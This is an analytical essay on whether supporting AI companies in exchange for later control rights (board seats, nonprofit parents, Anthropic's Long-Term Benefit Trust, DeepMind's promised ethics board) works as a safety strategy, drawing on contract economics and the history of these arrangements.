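# Counting on later control of an AI organization as a safety strategy

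## The strategy, the four bargains and what they assumed

Later control is a say over an organization's future decisions, obtained by supporting that organization now. In the safety strategy based on it, people who believe that artificial intelligence (AI) may become dangerous give money, labor, technology or a public endorsement to a company or laboratory that is building it. In return they, or someone they trust, receive a control right, meaning a legal power to decide or block something, for example by electing the company's directors or vetoing a sale. They may not use the right for years. It is meant for the time when the organization has built something hazardous and is under commercial pressure to release it.

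An early plan for OpenAI shows the idea in a simple form. In November 2015, shortly before the project's announcement, co-founder Sam Altman described the planned bylaws to Elon Musk, who became an early donor. In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk's backing would help at once, but the consent rule would have no effect until such technology existed.

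### Why support what one fears

A person who fears AI could instead stay out of the industry, pay outside researchers and critics, or press governments to regulate. The argument for investing in or joining a laboratory rests on a guess that it would find money and staff anyway, so that abstaining changes only whose views are heard there. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who regarded AI as a threat, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, two companies that build advanced AI. He gave his reason in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023): "I want to displace money that doesn't care." This works only if the worried investor's money replaces someone else's. If it adds to the total, the laboratory has more to spend and may make the faster progress that the investor feared.

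Paying outsiders has a different weakness, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaking organization that counted AI among its possible global catastrophes. It recommended $30 million for OpenAI, far more than it granted to groups that worked only on risk. It reasoned that if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that did not build leading systems itself. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan ten or more years ahead, and a place close to the work would let it respond to situations nobody had foreseen. Control rights appeal largely for this reason, since their buyer does not need to know beforehand what the danger will look like. Open Philanthropy also continued to pay outsiders. Its *Machine Intelligence Research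 Institute — General Support (2017)* sets out a grant of $3.75 million over three years to a research group concerned with AI risk, one eighth of what OpenAI got over the same length of time.

Anthropic said it designed its own safeguards partly because AI was moving so fast that the kinds of rules that restrain other hazardous industries had not yet caught up. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors, drew the opposite conclusion, writing in an article quoted by TIME that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". The two sides disagree about whether a private right can hold under very large financial pressure. A supporter who expects it to hold has less reason to press for a public law, though a person can seek both.

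### Boards, duties and shares

All four bargains worked through a board or a body with power over one. A board of directors is the small group at the top of a corporation that chooses and supervises the chief executive. The chief executive and other managers hire the staff and run the business day to day, so directors learn most of what happens from managers' reports. In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and Anthropic stresses in its account of its governance that nobody else has those powers.

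Directors can be sued for breaching their fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to use their power loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance owes this duty to the child, and the directors of a business owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. A director who wants to hold back a profitable product for safety reasons therefore has to consider how to justify the loss to them.

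A nonprofit parent, a charity that controls a for-profit company, changes whom the people in charge must serve. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duty to its mission, which they can put above the company's profits. When OpenAI created such a company, it had every investor and employee sign a statement that the company's obligation to its charter, a published set of principles, came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). A nonprofit can have this control without owning most of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the current version, in which the nonprofit held 26% of the company's equity when the arrangement took effect in October 2025, but alone appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

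A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The directors largely decide how to strike that balance. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its purpose. OpenAI says its company, which now has the same legal form, is "required" to advance its mission. Both descriptions can be true if directors must weigh the mission but only stockholders can sue over how they weigh it. The form therefore protects directors who already want to put safety first, but gives reluctant directors little reason to do so.

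Special share classes determine who chooses the directors. A company can issue some shares with votes, some with a claim on profits, and some with a power that no other share carries. Anthropic's stock market listing of 19 November 2026 shows how widely these rights can be separated. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the public bought Class A shares, while the seven co-founders held a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote. A single Class T share elects four of the seven directors and carries no economic rights. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) notes that the trustees choose directors but do not run daily operations.

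A company can combine these devices. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent over a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a special share. All of these devices give formal authority, the right to decide as written in law, contract or charter. Formal authority may or may not bring real authority, the ability to determine what actually happens.

### The four bargains

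The oldest bargain dates from January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program able to do intellectual work at least as well as a human. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) first reported the ethics board, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* described it as part of the deal. Five years later, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* gave a fuller account and reported a contract between the two companies. The table compares this bargain with the other three.

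| Bargain | Date | Who gave what | Right obtained | Intended moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics board for DeepMind | January 2014 | DeepMind's founders and investors sold Google the company and its technology, for $600 million by Hodson's account | An ethics board; according to Hodson, a contract gave it control of DeepMind's core AGI technology | The creation of AGI, whenever that came |
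| Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI | March 2017 | Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years and its open association with the laboratory | A seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, with joint oversight of safety and governance work | From the start, and above all if transformative AI came early |
| OpenAI's controlling nonprofit board | 2015; over a for-profit company from 2019 | Donors gave money and staff gave their labor; from 2019 investors gave capital for a capped return | Control by a board with a duty to the mission | A conflict between the mission and investors' returns, or the release of something dangerous |
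| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Forerunner 2021; Trust 2023 | Investors gave capital and staff gave their labor | Trustees with the power, after a phase-in, to elect a majority of directors | "Extreme events" and decisions with consequences far beyond the company |

Only the second row fits the definition closely. Open Philanthropy paid, its own executive director took the seat, and it wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership and not on what the money would buy. In the DeepMind sale, the safety-minded party was the seller, and it gave up the laboratory itself. The details of the right it got in return are also less certain than the rest of the table. Hodson's account of the contract came from an unnamed person familiar with the transaction, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

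OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Trust fit the pattern of a bargain only loosely, because the organizations set up both bodies themselves and no outsider traded anything for them. Instead, staff, donors and investors made the trade when they joined or paid because they relied on the structure. There is testimony to this effect for OpenAI. In June 2015, Altman offered Musk a place among five people who would govern the laboratory, in an email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Musk wrote, in a message listed by Tech Emails, that he did not want to pay for something that turned out to be heading the wrong way. Fortune (2024) reported that he later sued as a donor to the nonprofit. Twelve former employees asked to support his case in 2025. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) summarizes their argument that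 employees, donors and others had joined and supported OpenAI because of its commitments, including the nonprofit's controlling role.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further and declared that the charter had served to "attract and retain idealistic talent" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). He meant it as an accusation, but it is also evidence that the structure drew people in. The former employees wanted a court to hold OpenAI to its word, so they had a motive to stress their reliance on it. Markov also had a motive to keep quiet, since much of his savings was in OpenAI stock that a victory for Musk could devalue. Such testimony cannot show how many of them would have stayed away from a laboratory with an ordinary board.

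For Anthropic, the reliance is more of an inference. The company wrote a forerunner of the Trust into the documents for its first major investment round, in 2021, so investors at least knew of the arrangement when they invested. The documents do not show whether it attracted them or they put up with it.

Open Philanthropy could not instruct or replace anyone at OpenAI, but one of its own people sat on the board. An engineer who joins Anthropic because of the Trust has no vote among the trustees, and a small donor to OpenAI had no vote on its board. Both gave their support to one group of people and depended on another to use its power well.

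### The six assumptions

Each bargain depends on the same six assumptions to work as a safety measure. The following sections test those assumptions using economic theory, insiders' accounts, court records, company filings and comparable arrangements outside AI.

1. The right lasts. A farmer gives a village a field on condition that nobody builds on it, and twenty years later the council and a developer agree to rewrite the condition. Both OpenAI and Anthropic left room for change from the beginning. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed, and Anthropic allowed sufficiently large majorities of its stockholders to alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason was a sensible one, that few people get such a design right the first time, but any procedure for correcting a mistake can also serve to remove an obstacle.

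2. Its holder stays committed to safety. Tenants elect a neighbor to keep an eye on the building's manager, and after three years of friendly meetings she sees the repairs his way. People also move on. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a supporter is relying on strangers.

3. The holder learns of trouble in time. Parents who have forbidden parties hear about one from the neighbors the next morning. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week, and Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. A worrying result in an experiment might come up in neither way.

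4. The holder acts. At the end of a wedding a guest has the car keys of a friend who has drunk too much. The friend insists that he is fine, people are watching, and the guest hands the keys over. A decision to stop an AI project would probably involve disputed evidence too, and much more money.

5. The action holds. A homeowner dismisses her builder halfway through a new roof, finds that no other firm is free before the autumn rain, and has to take him back on his terms.

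6. The support costs less than the influence is worth. A woman lends a friend the money for a bar if he promises to close at midnight. He keeps the promise, but without her loan the street would have had no bar. The price can also be something other than money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, then what it really got from Open Philanthropy was endorsement as a safety project.

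The first five have to be true together. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 90% each, they hold about 59% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, but a plan can look sound at every step and still be more likely than not to fail. A right can also work without being openly used. Anthropic expects directors who answer to the Trust to weigh the public benefit in their ordinary decisions, because the trustees could replace them. A right that nobody has ever used may be working in this way or may have no effect, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

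A one-in-three chance does not make the strategy a bad one either. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also expected gains from the partnership that did not depend on a board vote, such as a better understanding of AI research and more standing for safety work. Long odds may be acceptable if money is the only cost. But if the support also brings dangerous AI closer, that harm is of the same kind as the benefit and may be just as large, so the size of the possible benefit is no longer enough to justify the strategy.

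## What theory says about control meant for later use

The best theoretical case for the strategy comes from the economics of contracts. In papers published in 1986 and 1990, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore started from the fact that no contract can cover everything. If a tenant five years into a lease wants an electric car charger in the yard, and the lease doesn't mention chargers, the landlord decides because the landlord owns the yard. Economists call this power to decide whatever a contract leaves open the "residual right of control." In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) note that a contract can also give someone the right to decide specified matters without making that person an owner, for example through a board seat or special shares.

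AI development produces many cases like the charger. When Open Philanthropy took its seat at OpenAI in March 2017, the laboratory had not yet built its first GPT language model. A grant agreement that listed forbidden products would have missed these models, and a list broad enough to include them might have ruled out most of the laboratory's work. Because the seat gave Open Philanthropy a vote on decisions as they arose, it did not need to list them in advance.

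The argument is strongest for a party that holds the whole residual right, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did over the company. A single director decides an unforeseen case only when the other directors are evenly split.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the argument carries over to AI at all. Matteo Gatti reviewed Tallarita's 2023 article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and quotes his central question: "what happens if the AI becomes uncontrollable?" A landlord can refuse the charger because the yard stays where it is, but a right over a machine is worth nothing once nobody can switch the machine off. The holder of that right must therefore use it before then, and may have to act while the evidence of danger is still weak.

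### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A right to decide is also of little use to someone who does not know what to decide. Aghion and Tirole modeled this problem with a principal who holds the formal authority, such as a board of directors, and an agent who works for the principal, such as the company's management. The principal and agent can carry out one of several projects, which look alike at first, or do nothing. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that they would not choose blindly. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects would bring, and learns either everything or nothing.

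If the principal learns the answer, she picks her favorite project. If only the agent learns it, he proposes his own favorite and she approves, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. Their expected payoffs are:

Principal: U_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

Agent: U_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

- U_P and U_A are what the principal and the agent can expect to gain.
- E is the probability that the principal learns what the projects would bring, and e is the probability that the agent does.
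- B is the principal's gain from her favorite project, and b is the agent's gain from his.
- α (alpha) is the share of B that the principal can expect if the agent's favorite goes ahead. β (beta) is the share of b that the agent can expect if hers does. Both lie above 0 and go up to 1, which means full agreement.
- g_P(E) and g_A(e) are the costs of the effort each puts into learning.

Suppose a board has a 20% chance of learning enough to judge for itself (E = 0.2) and the managers have an 80% chance (e = 0.8). The board then makes the choice in 20% of cases. In the other 80% it depends on the managers, who know enough 80% of the time. They therefore decide in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all cases, because the board approves what they propose even though it could overrule them. In the remaining 16% neither side knows enough and nothing happens.

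The value of the formal right can be calculated from the same numbers. Suppose the board's favorite project is worth 100 to it, and the managers' favorite is worth half as much to it on average (α = 0.5). The board can then expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.64 × 50 = 52, not counting its effort. If the managers held the formal right instead, and everyone worked just as hard, the board could expect 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 44. The right adds only 8 because it matters only when both sides know enough and the board can replace the managers' choice with its own. Choosing managers who share the board's aims could be worth more. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the board's expected gain by about 19.

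In the model, the principal investigates more when she has more at stake and when she trusts the agent less. She investigates less when she has many things to supervise, and she is more likely to approve without investigating properly when the decision is urgent. When several principals share the benefit of investigating, each may leave the work to the others. Part-time directors or trustees who oversee a company racing to release its next product have most of these problems at once. Closer supervision also discourages the agent, who puts less work into finding good projects when he expects the principal to overrule him.

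The principal could ask the agent for help, but the agent may not want her to know more. In the model, he gains from a better-informed principal only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, the managers would have to expect more than 80% of their best outcome from the board's favorite project to gain from a better-informed board. Managers who want to release a system that the board might block expect much less than that, so they have a reason to keep their doubts from the board. This bears on the assumption that the holder of a control right learns of trouble in time.

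The model assumes that an uninformed principal approves the agent's preferred project because she expects it to do her some good, which may not fit safety decisions. A director who thinks that an unexamined release would on average do harm should refuse it until she knows more. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one project would cost the principal money. If the agent can prove his claims, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not that project. A rule that requires consent before release, like the one Altman described to Musk in 2015, gives managers the same reason to produce evidence. They have less reason to do so if the only check is a power to replace directors, because the release may already have happened by the time it is used.

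### How leverage moves after the bargain

Later control resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent may start a project without asking, and the principal may stop it afterwards but loses something by intervening. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a legislature that can impeach a president. The principal steps in only when she would gain more than she would lose. Suppose stopping a project is worth 50 to a board in an ordinary dispute and 200 in a grave one. If the board loses 100 by intervening, it steps in only when the dispute is grave, which is what supporters of a safety-minded board want. If it loses 250, it never steps in, even though its formal powers are the same.

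In a growing AI company this cost is likely to rise, partly because the donor pays before the laboratory has to honor her conditions. Until she pays, she can take her money elsewhere, so the laboratory has a reason to accept those conditions. Afterwards, she has a right that works only if other people respect it. Paying in installments, as Open Philanthropy did over three years, lets a donor keep her leverage for longer. Sellers of a whole company, like DeepMind's founders, lose most of their leverage on the day of the sale and keep only what comes from the buyer's need for their future work.

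Meanwhile, the company comes to depend more on others. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in early 2023 was more than 300 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, and much of it probably took the form of computing credits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Altman's remark that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. A supplier can threaten to stop at any time, which gives it leverage that an early donor loses once she has given all she had.

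Staff can leave too, and some do so out of concern for safety. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, quit in May 2024, complained publicly that products had taken priority, and moved to Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. If most of a company's irreplaceable staff felt as he did, their power to leave would strengthen a cautious board. The effect of growth on later control therefore depends on what the staff want, which is influenced by their pay.

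### Drift in AI companies

In a 2017 paper, Hart and another economist, Luigi Zingales, described "amoral drift", the tendency of companies listed on a stock exchange to give up social commitments over time. A bidder might offer a high price for a company's shares because he plans to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder with 100 shares out of 10 million may dislike pollution, but her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and sells. When enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this have the company pollute first, so that no bidder can offer shareholders more. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximize share value, so drift can occur without a bidder.

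To prevent drift, Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for example through unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic did something very similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. Young companies rarely have enough cash to pay scarce engineers and suppliers what they could demand, and banks seldom lend to such companies, so the companies pay partly in shares. An engineer who earns only a salary prefers a stable employer, but one who also holds shares gains far more if a risky product succeeds. The chapter calls people in this position "superstakeholders", because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving.

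The chapter offers superstakeholders as a speculative explanation for why OpenAI's staff revolted when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Their shares gave them a great deal to lose. A sale of those shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But employees may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had acted badly, and the theory cannot separate these motives from the financial one.

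The chapter's remedies are meant to change what these people want. A company could give employees more shares at the end of three years if it had met its safety goals, and fewer if it had caused accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted could measure it generously. Three years may also be too short for the damage to show. Another proposal is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, so existing shareholders would pay for the change. This needs lenders who will accept a low return, and the chapter points out that a private company cannot seek them among the general public. Anthropic's listing removed that legal obstacle, but a company of its size would need very many such lenders.

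The listing also gave Anthropic the kind of public shareholders described in the original theory. A hostile bidder would not gain control, since the Trust's share elects a majority of the directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic will also stagger directors' terms once most of its co-founders and their special stock have gone, so that shareholders cannot replace every elected director at once. Neither measure reduces the staff's interest in a high share price, although employees who can sell their shares on an exchange may have less reason to panic in a crisis.

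According to Gatti, Tallarita sees another weakness: a rival can hire a company's leaders and engineers and put them to work without the company's restrictions, which amounts to buying the company without paying its owners. Tallarita also expects a company with a watertight ban on putting profit first to raise less money than competitors that leave the matter vague. Anthropic's experience counts somewhat against this prediction. The Standard put the company's expected value at listing at $1.5 trillion, so the Trust had not deterred investors. But they may have invested because they thought the Trust would never cost them much, which would fit Tallarita's view.

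Tallarita concludes that governments should control dangerous AI about as strictly as they control nuclear or biological hazards, while companies keep experimenting with better boards. Gatti replies that wide discretion works for investors because pay and competition already push managers toward profit, and that no similar force pushes them toward safety. Until someone finds one, he thinks, companies need more specific contracts, perhaps with vetoes over certain sensitive matters. But whoever writes a specific clause has to guess what the danger will be, which is the problem that made residual control attractive in the first place. A veto over a broad class of decisions, such as the release of any new model, requires less guessing but gives the holder more to review, and in Aghion and Tirole's model an overloaded holder approves more without looking.

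Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize these boards for the power they hold, objecting that "self-appointed mission guardians" can override investors and decide how much profit to give up. They found only one earlier use of such guardians, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and they call the conflict built into OpenAI and Anthropic "potentially unmanageable". Their objection is compatible with the theory of drift, because a board can have enough power to start a damaging fight but not enough to win it.

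Gadinis (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that corporate governance already regulates AI. He observes that Musk and Altman fought over the future of the technology through a lawsuit about corporate control rather than in Congress. The lawsuit is good evidence that people with a great deal at stake think control rights are worth fighting over, but weaker evidence that these rights make anyone more careful.

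### What the odds are worth

The theory suggests that the weakest of the first five assumptions behind later control is the fifth, that the action holds. The following probabilities are illustrative, not based on data, and each one assumes that the earlier conditions are met. Suppose the right lasts with probability 0.8, its holder stays committed to safety with probability 0.7, the holder learns of trouble in time with probability 0.6, the holder acts with probability 0.7, and the action holds with probability 0.4. The probability that all five assumptions are true is the product of these numbers, about 9%.

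Whether 9% is enough depends on the sixth assumption, which concerns how much money the support takes and how much risk it adds. Suppose, again only for illustration, that without the support the laboratory would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a successful intervention always prevents it. The right then lowers the risk from 5% to about 4.5%. Many people who fear such a catastrophe would consider that reduction worth $30 million if the support had no other downside. But if the support also makes the laboratory faster and raises the original risk to 6%, the right lowers it only to about 5.4%, which is still higher than the 5% risk without the bargain. The strategy breaks even when the support raises the risk by about a tenth, from 5% to roughly 5.5%. This estimate favors the strategy, because it assumes that no rival releases the same dangerous system after the laboratory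 holds back.

The calculation goes wrong if it takes the five probabilities from quiet years and treats the steps as independent. Large sums of money can affect all five steps at once, because they give investors a reason to rewrite the right, give managers a reason to hide bad news, and make the holder hesitate and the staff resist. People are also most likely to contest the right when the most money is at stake.

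A second made-up example shows the size of the error. Each of the five steps has a 90% chance of holding in calm periods and a 50% chance under heavy commercial pressure, and the company is calm three quarters of the time. Each step therefore holds 80% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 33%. If the dangerous decision came at a random moment, the true figure would be about 45%, because the steps tend to succeed together in calm periods. If it comes under pressure, the figure is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A supporter who buys control for a crisis should use the 3% figure, and years of good relations with the company are little evidence of how the steps would hold under pressure.

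Theory identifies these mechanisms but cannot show how often they operate in real companies. Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, examining who benefited from past decisions, and counting how often superiors overruled subordinates. The count can be misleading, because subordinates stop proposing what they know their superiors will refuse. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organization court, since people have good reason to court whoever really decides.

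## Insiders' accounts of the ethics board Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind's founders bargained from a strong position. In 2013 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had plenty of cash and, by Hodson's account, a plan to fund their research by designing games, so they did not have to sell. Facebook also wanted the company, and Elon Musk, one of its first investors, tried at some point to buy it with Tesla stock, as the journalist Parmy Olson told Hendrix (2024) in *The Race for AI Supremacy*. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million.

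In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that to the best of his knowledge another offer was better in purely financial terms. He said the founders chose Google partly because it promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn had not been privy to the negotiations. If he is right, the founders gave up money as well as their company, partly to get the board.

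Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity with access to Google's money and computers, and Google could not take control of its intellectual property unilaterally. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis's recollection that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." In exchange, Google became the sole shareholder. The early investors took a return of 5,000% and gave up their say in the company. The founders kept their jobs but no longer held shares that they could refuse to sell.

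Neither company has published the agreement, so the account of its ethics terms still rests on Hodson's one unnamed source. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The book gives his side in unusual detail, but he has reason to remember having bargained hard. A *Book review* of the biography on LessWrong, an online forum, credits Suleyman with pressing Google hardest for the board. Tallinn and Hassabis both said on the record that Google promised some kind of board, so that much is well established, but there is much weaker evidence that the promise was legally binding.

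### What the board would control

According to Hodson's source, the contract that gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology was called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior barristers in London drafted it, and both companies signed it in the year before the sale. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind kept the membership secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the founders had enough votes to overrule Google.

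The choice of signatories raises a further doubt, because once Google owned all of DeepMind, it could have DeepMind agree to change the contract. The founders could have guarded against this by signing in their own names, or by giving the board's members a right to sue, but Hodson does not report whether they did. An outsider probably could not have sued to enforce the contract, since generally only the parties to a contract can do so.

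The board's power would begin only when somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and Hodson does not say who would decide. Until then, on the reported terms, Google could sell DeepMind's less capable systems without asking the board.

Others saw a more modest role for an ethics board. Patrick Lin, an ethicist quoted in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, thought such a board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook. Tallinn expected the board to "oversee and consult". Hassabis said in January 2016 that its purpose for the time being was largely to educate its members. An advisory board can be useful, but it has no control rights. The public statements about DeepMind's board fit an advisory body at least as well as the powerful one in Hodson's account.

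### A single meeting

After the first news of the board in 2014, the public learned very little about it. The Guardian asked for three years and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that nothing had yet warranted an announcement. A year later the company still would not confirm that the board had officially met. A spokesperson said that experts from outside AI needed a lot of time to get up to speed. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, defended the silence, arguing that for a body concerned with long-term issues, it mattered more to do the job well than quickly.

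In August 2024, TIME reported that the board had met only once and that the AI Principles, a Google-wide ethics policy, soon replaced it. Google adopted those principles in 2018. If the single meeting had taken place by the time Hassabis spoke in January 2016, the board then went about two years or longer without meeting before it was replaced. Hodson's sources nevertheless described it as a working safeguard in 2019, after the principles had come out. Both accounts could be true if the contract remained in effect but nobody convened the board.

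TIME gives no reason for the lapse. The board may have had nothing to decide, because AGI did not exist. Its members may also have lost interest once the founders turned to the more ambitious plan of leaving Google.

### The health panel

It is easier to trace what happened to a promise of oversight at DeepMind's health division, because its partners were public hospitals that had to answer freedom of information requests. The division built Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Suleyman, who led the division, set up a review panel of prominent, unpaid outsiders who could speak freely in public. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

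In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that it would absorb DeepMind's. The hospitals had three days' notice. Mike Bracken, a member of the panel, had already quit in December 2017 because he considered it window-dressing, according to several people Hodson describes as familiar with the event. They said that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. If their account is true, Suleyman, the founder who pressed Google hardest for an ethics board, was unwilling to give comparable power to the people overseeing his own work. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought Bracken underrated it, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticize the company openly.

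The panel could embarrass DeepMind but could not stop the takeover. The hospitals had more protection because, according to DeepMind, their contracts would move to Google only if they consented. Google could not consent on their behalf because it owned DeepMind, not the hospitals.

### The attempts to leave

DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to break away from Google. Olson told Hendrix that they designed a "global interest corporation", something like a nonprofit or a United Nations body, with an ethics board to govern any AGI. They approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the UN and universities, and some agreed to serve. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal described the same effort, citing unnamed insiders. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders wanted a legal structure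 used by nonprofits because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

The founders spent years seeking a new structure in these talks, which suggests that they did not fully trust the 2014 contract to keep AGI out of Google's hands. They may also have wanted freedom in matters the contract did not cover, such as budgets and products.

The founders' remaining leverage came largely from their staff. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. But DeepMind also depended on its owner's money. In 2017 it billed other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, £54 million for its services and still lost £282 million. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with all their money from the sale. Such a delay suggests that Google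 still needed the founders, and it made leaving more expensive for them.

Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told the staff on a video call in late April, and said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Google had promised Tallinn's "neutral" board in 2014, but most members of this one would be senior Google executives, whose own decisions might need checking.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then made Google want its researchers in one place. About five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI team, under Hassabis's leadership. The merger gave him more people and more influence inside Google, but it ended the separate entity he had negotiated in 2013.

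### The military condition

The ban on military use was simpler than the ethics board because it did not need anyone to call a meeting or recognize AGI, and a sale to an army is easier to identify than a dangerous experiment. Its exact scope is uncertain, though. Hassabis's version covers military and intelligence purposes. TIME reported in 2024 that the promise covered military and surveillance purposes, while the introduction to its April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, refers to "military or weapons purposes". A ban on weapons alone would let Google sell payroll software to an army, which a ban on all military purposes would not allow.

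In 2018, DeepMind and its founders publicly pledged not to take part in or support the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. That year Google also dropped a military contract after employee protests and published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles applied to all of Google, but they allowed other sales to armies. In practice, a company policy that Google could rewrite without asking DeepMind had replaced a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google.

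Google later bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a protest letter asking management to investigate who was using the technology, cut off military users and create a new body to keep them out. Three months later management had done none of this, according to four people who spoke to TIME. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, had assured employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of use. But several Google workers said that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what its government customers did, which would make those terms hard to enforce.

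On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he insisted that the company's values had not changed. He said that language models were now widely available from both Chinese and Western developers, and that democratic values were under threat. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them anyway. His point about availability has some force, because a refusal by DeepMind that might have denied armies something valuable in 2014 denies them less if a competitor sells them a similar model.

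Two months later, TIME asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. He said no, and described the company's fundamental principle as a requirement that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that this is not a principle, because people commit to a principle beforehand so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. His objection applies to later control because the buyer of a control right wants protection from decisions that look reasonable to the people who make them under pressure.

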